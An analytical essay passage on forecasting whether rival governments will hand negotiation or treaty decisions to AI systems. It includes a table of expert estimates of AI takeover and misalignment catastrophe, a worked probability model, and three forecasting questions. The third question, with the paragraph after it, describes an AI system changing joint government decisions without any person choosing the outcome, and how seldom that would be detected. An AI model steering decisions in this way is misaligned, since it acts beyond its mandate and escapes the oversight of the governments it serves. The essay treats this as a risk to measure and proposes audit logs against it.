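Sceptics think that political problems do not come from a lack of intelligence. Chatham House argued in 2018 that politics may be among the hardest activities to automate, because it is how people weigh competing aims against each other. It also expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. That forecast now looks too slow, but the argument about politics does not depend on it. Even a brilliant adviser cannot say whether a country should care more about its fishermen or its gas industry, or make a state keep a promise that it has become strong enough to break.

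But states sometimes hand difficult decisions to bodies that cannot enforce them. The International Court of Justice has no troops, yet Nigeria began withdrawing from the disputed Bakassi peninsula in 2006 after losing its case against Cameroon. The withdrawal took years and further talks. The court also had decades of precedent and human judges whom states had helped to elect, all of which an AI would lack at first. An AI could earn some trust by handling small disputes well, so the sceptics' argument is stronger for the next few years than for the next fifty.

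Chatham House also argued in 2018 that policymakers who already trust their analysts would be unlikely to hand the work to an unproven system. That argument has weakened too, because a ministry that has lost many of its analysts can no longer choose to rely on them.

### Forecasts on nearby questions

Published forecasts mostly concern what AI will be able to do, not what governments will let it do.

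| Forecast | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Survey published in February 2026 | Median of 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2033 (public) |
| AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Ege Erdil; Daniel Kokotajlo | About 20%; over 50% |
| Superintelligence within a year if development does not slow | Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Perhaps 1 in 3 |
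| AI takeover within a year | Paul Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% |
| AI misalignment prevents normal life within a year | Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | Perhaps 20% |

The survey results come from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, and Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates come from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, included deaths, enslavement and collateral damage such as major wars, so his estimate covers more than a takeover. Dellinger notes that some people giving these warnings work for nonprofits that need to raise money, though they also know the field well.

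All three groups in the survey seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, since the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Whether AI has "beaten" them still depends on the rule used. One respondent objected that, with enough attempts, some system would pass the mark by luck. If each fortnightly round carries an independent 5 percent chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in a year is 74 percent. A question about diplomacy needs a rule that can't be met through luck, publicity or a loosely worded headline.

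### A worked estimate

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2030, two particular rival governments will let an AI settle a term that binds them both. The forecaster's numbers are invented to show the method. There is a 0.9 chance that the AI will be skilled enough. If it is, there is a 0.2 chance that both governments will give it a mandate. If they do, there is a 0.2 chance that they will be willing to rely on it. If they are, there is a 0.5 chance that they will find an adequate way to check it. Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent.

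| Change to the estimate | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Adequate skill is certain | 2.0% |
| The governments go ahead without an adequate check | 3.6% |
| Once both have given a mandate, they rely on the AI with probability 0.6 | 5.4% |
| An independent unauthorised route adds a 5% chance of its own | 6.7% |

In this estimate, better AI barely raises the chance unless it also makes governments more willing to use it. Dropping the check doubles the chance and makes the outcome more dangerous. The unauthorised route contributes more than the authorised one, so refining the authorised route's 1.8 percent would improve only the smaller part of the estimate.

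The multiplication is correct only if each number assumes that the earlier conditions hold. People often estimate each condition separately instead, and then the result depends heavily on what the conditions have in common. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis that makes governments desperate for help. In a crisis, a mandate and reliance each have a 0.6 chance, and an adequate check has a 0.7 chance. Without a crisis, the chances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.45. Averaged over both futures, they are still 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, but the chance that all the conditions hold together is now 4.9 percent, nearly all of it from the crisis. Without knowing how the conditions are related, the four separate estimates are consistent with any answer from zero to 20 percent.

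The scope of the question can matter even more. If 20 pairs of rivals each had a 1.8 percent chance, and each pair decided independently of the others, the chance that at least one pair did it would be about 30 percent. Real governments would copy or avoid one another's experiments, so the true number could be quite different. But an estimate for "two governments somewhere" should be much higher than one for the United States and China.

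### Three questions for forecasters

These questions cover mandates for AI systems, reliance on them, and coordination by them without authorisation. An "AI system" here is one that produces its own proposals or judgements rather than applying a fixed formula, and a "government" is the national government of a UN member state. If the evidence is ambiguous on the closing date, the answer is no.

1. *Before 1 January 2029, will two governments confirm that an AI system made or accepted offers in a negotiation between them?* The answer is yes if each government publishes a document or makes an on-the-record statement that names the negotiation, and if the AI chose at least one offer within limits that people had set, without a person approving that offer before it went to the other side. Drafting, translation, simulations and purchases do not count.

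2. *Before 1 January 2031, will a treaty in force between two governments give legal effect to an AI system's finding?* The text must be public. It must name the system or require the parties to choose one, and the system's finding must take effect unless a person or a committee overturns it. Setting a fishing quota or ruling on a breach would count. Flagging a site for inspectors to consider would not. To test reliance by rivals, forecasters should also estimate the chance that such a treaty will include two governments of which one had sanctions on the other in the ten years before signature.

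3. *Before 1 January 2029, will an official body find that an AI system changed what two or more governments did jointly, in a way that no person had chosen?* The body must be a court, a parliamentary inquiry, a government auditor or a government institute that tests AI. It must name the governments and the decision, and conclude that the decision would probably have been different without the AI. Press reports and anonymous claims do not count, and neither does an operation in which a person chose the outcome.

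A "no" on the third question would be only weak evidence that no such steering had happened. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that it happens by 2029 and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that an official body discovers it and publishes the finding in time. The question then has a 1 percent chance of resolving yes. If it resolves no, the chance that an AI has steered two governments falls only from 5 percent to about 4. Governments could make a "no" more informative by keeping logs of the AI advice behind joint decisions and letting auditors read them.
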